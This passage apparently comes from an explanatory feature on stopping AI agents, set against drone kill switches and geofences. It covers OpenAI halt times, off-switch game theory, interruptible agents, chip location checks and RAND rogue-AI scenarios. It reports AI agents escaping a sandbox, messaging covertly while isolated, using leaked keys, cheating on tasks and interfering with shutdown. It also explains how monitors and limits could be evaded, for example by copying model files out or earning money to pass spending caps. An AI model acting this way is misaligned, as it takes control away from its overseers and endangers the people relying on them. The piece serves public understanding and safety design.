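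The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order. In September, about 9,000 seconds passed between the alert and the manual stop, so a faster switch would have made little difference unless the order had also come sooner. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Such procedures would remove the wait for a human decision but would also cause more stops from false alarms.

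A large group of agents can do a lot in just 35 seconds. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. In 35 seconds, a group of that size does as much work as one agent would do in 97 hours.

The last step in stopping a machine is confirming that it has stopped, which is harder for an agent than it first appears. Control Room can show that it has refused further output, but a program the agent started earlier may still be running, and a message the agent sent may still have an effect. An operator therefore needs to check the agent's running programs, its outside accounts and any files it copied.

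### False information and lost monitoring

Like a drone that navigates by satellite, an AI agent has to work out its situation from information that may be wrong. It may need to know who is giving an instruction, whether it is being tested and which systems it is allowed to use. Someone can plant false instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read, much as a spoofer sends a drone a false position.

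Conflicting instructions can mislead an agent even without an attacker. In the evaluation where the model got past its sandbox, OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's internal chat service. But the model followed the task's public instructions, which were to post them on an outside website.

A digital signature can prove who wrote an instruction, but it doesn't make a model give that instruction more weight. Blocking access to the outside website is a stronger safeguard because the limit holds even if the agent misunderstands what it is allowed to do.

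False information can also mislead monitors. OpenAI's monitors read the model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it acts. A model is easier to catch if it writes down its plan to cheat. But research, including work at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, has found that this text does not always accurately describe a model's motives or goals, according to Fortune. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions.

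A monitor that relies only on an AI agent's written reasoning depends on a single source, like a geofence that relies only on GPS. Logs of network traffic, file changes and commands provide a second source, as long as the agent can't alter them.

The operator also has to decide what an agent should do when monitoring fails. Operators of jammed drones face a hard choice between resisting interference and keeping the ability to stop the drone. The choice is usually easier for an agent in a laboratory, because a pause does little damage and the work can resume from a saved copy. It is harder when a business depends on the agent, because if the agent pauses whenever monitoring fails, anyone who can disable the monitoring can shut down the business.

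### Credentials that expire

Agents reach other systems with credentials, such as passwords and access keys. If a key expires after an hour unless the operator renews it, the agent's access lapses without anyone having to send a stop order. The system that checks the key enforces the deadline, so a fault in the agent can't extend it, which is an advantage over a timer inside a weapon.

An expiry deadline applies only to keys that the operator issued. TechSpot reports that OpenAI agents used developer keys they had found online to obtain data from the US Census Bureau. In another case, an internal model published a researcher's access key in a public repository while trying to cheat on a task. A short lifetime limits the damage from such a leak, although it doesn't protect information that someone has already copied. A key that lasts an hour and leaks at a random moment remains usable for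 30 minutes on average, compared with about six months for a key that lasts a year.

### Many copies of one model

AI agents are easier to stop than a swarm of drones, as long as they run on their developer's computers. Each drone carries its own processor, but these agents need shared machines for every step, so the developer can stop them all by refusing their requests.

This advantage shrinks as the system spreads. Axios points out that very strong AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one would not stop them. Stan relays a Bloomberg report that a company may not control all the data centres its model uses, and that data centres are built to avoid single points of failure. That redundancy keeps a service running during a power cut, but it also makes the service harder to shut down deliberately.

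Copies of a model can also work together in ways their operator didn't intend. During the July escape, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. If one of them had been stopped, the others would still have had whatever it had already shared.

Drones that only compare positions with each other can't detect an error common to all of them. Similarly, a monitor built from the same model as the agent might overlook what the agent overlooks. Using a different model reduces this risk, though models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes. Simple rules that involve no AI model, such as a fixed list of permitted connections, are more clearly independent of the agent.

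### Where the comparison fails

Stopping software is different from stopping a drone because software can be copied. A drone is in one place, and its wreck shows that it is no longer flying. If an agent copies a model's files to an outside computer, halting the original has no effect on the copy.

Copying a one-terabyte model takes about 2.2 hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, slightly less than OpenAI took to stop the September run after the alert. Limiting outgoing traffic to a thousandth of that speed would stretch the transfer to about 93 days. There is no report that the September agent tried to copy itself, and its limited connection might not have allowed it.

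An agent also has no battery or fuel tank to limit how long it runs. It can continue for as long as someone supplies computing power, so the closest equivalent is a spending limit on its account. Unlike a drone, which can't refuel itself in the air, an agent could get around its limit by earning or stealing money.

The most important difference between a drone and an AI agent is that the agent may reason about the limit. A faulty drone strays towards the edge of its geofence by accident, but an agent that treats a barrier as an obstacle to its task may search for a gap. In some experiments, AI models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish their work. An agent's own misbehaviour can therefore look like an attack, and failure rates measured on systems that weren't looking for a way out are much less useful for predicting whether a limit will hold.

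Software also gives the defender some large advantages. An AI developer can record every command an agent issues and every connection it attempts, whereas the aircraft at Goodwood carried no data recorder. The developer can also start with all connections closed and open only the necessary ones, while a drone begins its flight in open air.

Halt systems for AI agents can also be tested far more quickly than those for rockets. Demonstrating 99.9% reliability takes 2,995 successful trials. A rocket range testing once a week would need more than 57 years to complete them, while a developer testing its halt system on a harmless job once a minute would finish in about 50 hours.

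This calculation works for ordinary faults in the halt system, such as a broken connection or a wrong setting. It works less well for the agent's behaviour, because thousands of nearly identical tests may all miss the same weakness, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. Each new model also requires new evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the company's work towards structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, like those in other safety-critical industries. The company considers it hard to make these arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models become more complex in unexpected ways at each new level of capability.

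### The off-switch game

Designers want a machine that can reason about its off switch to have a reason to leave the switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when it would have one. In the paper's model, a robot is meant to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

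Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The human knows which is true.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad.

The robot does best by deferring to the human, even though it estimates that the action is probably good, because it benefits from what the human knows. It needs no built-in rule of obedience to do this.

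The advantage of deferring to a human disappears if the robot is certain what its action is worth. A robot that is sure the action is worth +10 expects 10 whether it acts or defers to a human who never makes mistakes. If it believes the human sometimes makes mistakes, it expects to do better by bypassing the switch.

To include human error, let p be the robot's probability that the action is good and e the chance that the human chooses wrongly. Acting is worth 20p − 10, and deferring is worth 10p − 10e.

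| Robot's confidence that the action is good (p) | Acting | Deferring to a perfect human | Deferring to a human who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

When the robot favours acting, deferring is better only if the human's error rate, e, is less than 1 − p, the robot's estimate of its own chance of being wrong. A robot that is 60% confident should defer to anyone who is wrong less than 40% of the time, but one that is 95% confident should defer only to someone who is wrong less than 5% of the time. Because the calculation uses the robot's own confidence, an overconfident robot will bypass a human who knows better.

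Ignoring the human is sometimes reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. In part of their analysis, they assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which makes deferring to them more attractive for dangerous actions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reworks the model to handle other kinds of belief and human error.

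The model also implies that a robot has less reason to obey stop orders if it suspects they come from an attacker. If someone presses the switch at random half the time, regardless of whether the action is good, deferring is worth 1 and acting is worth 2, so the robot does better by acting. Authenticating stop orders would therefore protect the robot's incentive to obey as well as the channel itself.

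Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible about what the human wants, because it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. They also assumed that the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision about the switch. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what the human wants from that source and then decide for itself.

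The result is also limited because the robot in the game already has the right goal, to benefit the human. Developers don't build today's language models around an explicit estimate of what an action is worth to a person. The result is therefore more useful as design advice than as a prediction of what a current agent will do.

### Learning from interruptions

Interruptions can also distort what a machine learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) examines this problem. A warehouse robot might earn 10 points for fetching a box from outside and 6 for sorting one indoors. If staff stop half of its outdoor trips because of rain, and it earns nothing on those, its outdoor trips average only 5 points, so it learns to stay indoors. A more capable machine might learn to avoid the staff.

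Their solution is to keep the interruptions from affecting what the robot learns about the value of its actions. Off-policy learning methods can do this because they estimate how well the robot would do if it followed the best course, even when it did something else. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, such methods can still learn the best behaviour for the given reward, as if no one had interfered. The interruptions can't happen too often, because the robot still needs enough uninterrupted experience to learn from.

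The off-switch game gives a machine a reason to accept being stopped, while Orseau and Armstrong's method keeps it from learning to avoid stops as it experiences them. Their method wouldn't restrain a machine that already understands what the switch does and calculates that it will achieve more by disabling the switch.

### Checking where AI chips are

Governments have also considered a kind of geofence for the specialised chips that train and run large AI models. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful chips, which gives smugglers an incentive to move them to forbidden destinations. A location check could reveal that a chip had been moved there, without relying on satellites.

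A trusted server sends the chip a message it couldn't have predicted, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply takes time t, the chip can be no farther away than

d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light. A round trip of 10 milliseconds places the chip within about 1,500 km. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the real distance is usually less than 1,000 km.

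This check is much harder to fool than a GPS receiver, because a chip's owner who delays the reply can only make the chip seem farther away, while a satellite spoofer can shift a drone's apparent position in any direction. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore rules out mainland China. A 30-millisecond reply allows a distance of up to 4,500 km, so the chip could be in China or on a slow network in Malaysia. The check therefore works best if the owner has to prove that the chip is close enough. It also depends on the key staying inside the chip, since a computer near the server could otherwise answer in its place.

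The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would require location verification for export-controlled AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. Exporters would have to report chips that turned up in the wrong place. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring such checks.

Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, objects to mandatory kill switches and backdoors, arguing that hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. A location check can work without being able to turn a chip off, but foreign buyers may not trust that it lacks that ability. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. An optional check can help owners find stolen chips, but smugglers would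 not install it.

The objection about kill switches has some merit, given how speed caps on satellite internet terminals affected Ukraine's drones in October and November 2026. A government that could disable chips abroad would have power over every hospital and company that relied on them. A check that only reports location avoids most of this danger but does less to contain AI, because it can't show what a chip is computing, and an escaped model could run on chips that are where they should be.

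### Stopping a model that has spread

American politicians have proposed several kill switches for AI itself, but disagree about who should control them. Stan reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the switch with the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order that month telling state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works. The regular checks are the most valuable part of these proposals, because OpenAI's automatic stop failed although the company expected it to work.

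All of these switches depend on someone controlling the computers that run the model. For the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered what the United States could do if a catastrophically dangerous AI had already spread around the world. He examined three options:

- Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space might damage the electronics the AI needs. Covering a tenth of the world's land could take about 150 explosions, and buildings would shield many computers. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.
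- A shutdown of the global internet might slow the AI's spread, but the network is built to route around damage. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate.
- Specialised AI tools could compete with the rogue AI for computing power or hunt it down. They don't yet exist, and their operators might lose control of them too.

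Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable and that preventing such a situation matters most. He deliberately excluded local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, so his findings don't count against them. But the findings do suggest that local measures have to work early, while the operator still knows where every copy of the AI is.

Governments would also need to know who or what was attacking them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to work out who was responsible. An attack by an escaped model may look much like one by a foreign state using AI, and a government that guesses wrong could retaliate against a country whose help it needs to shut the agents down.
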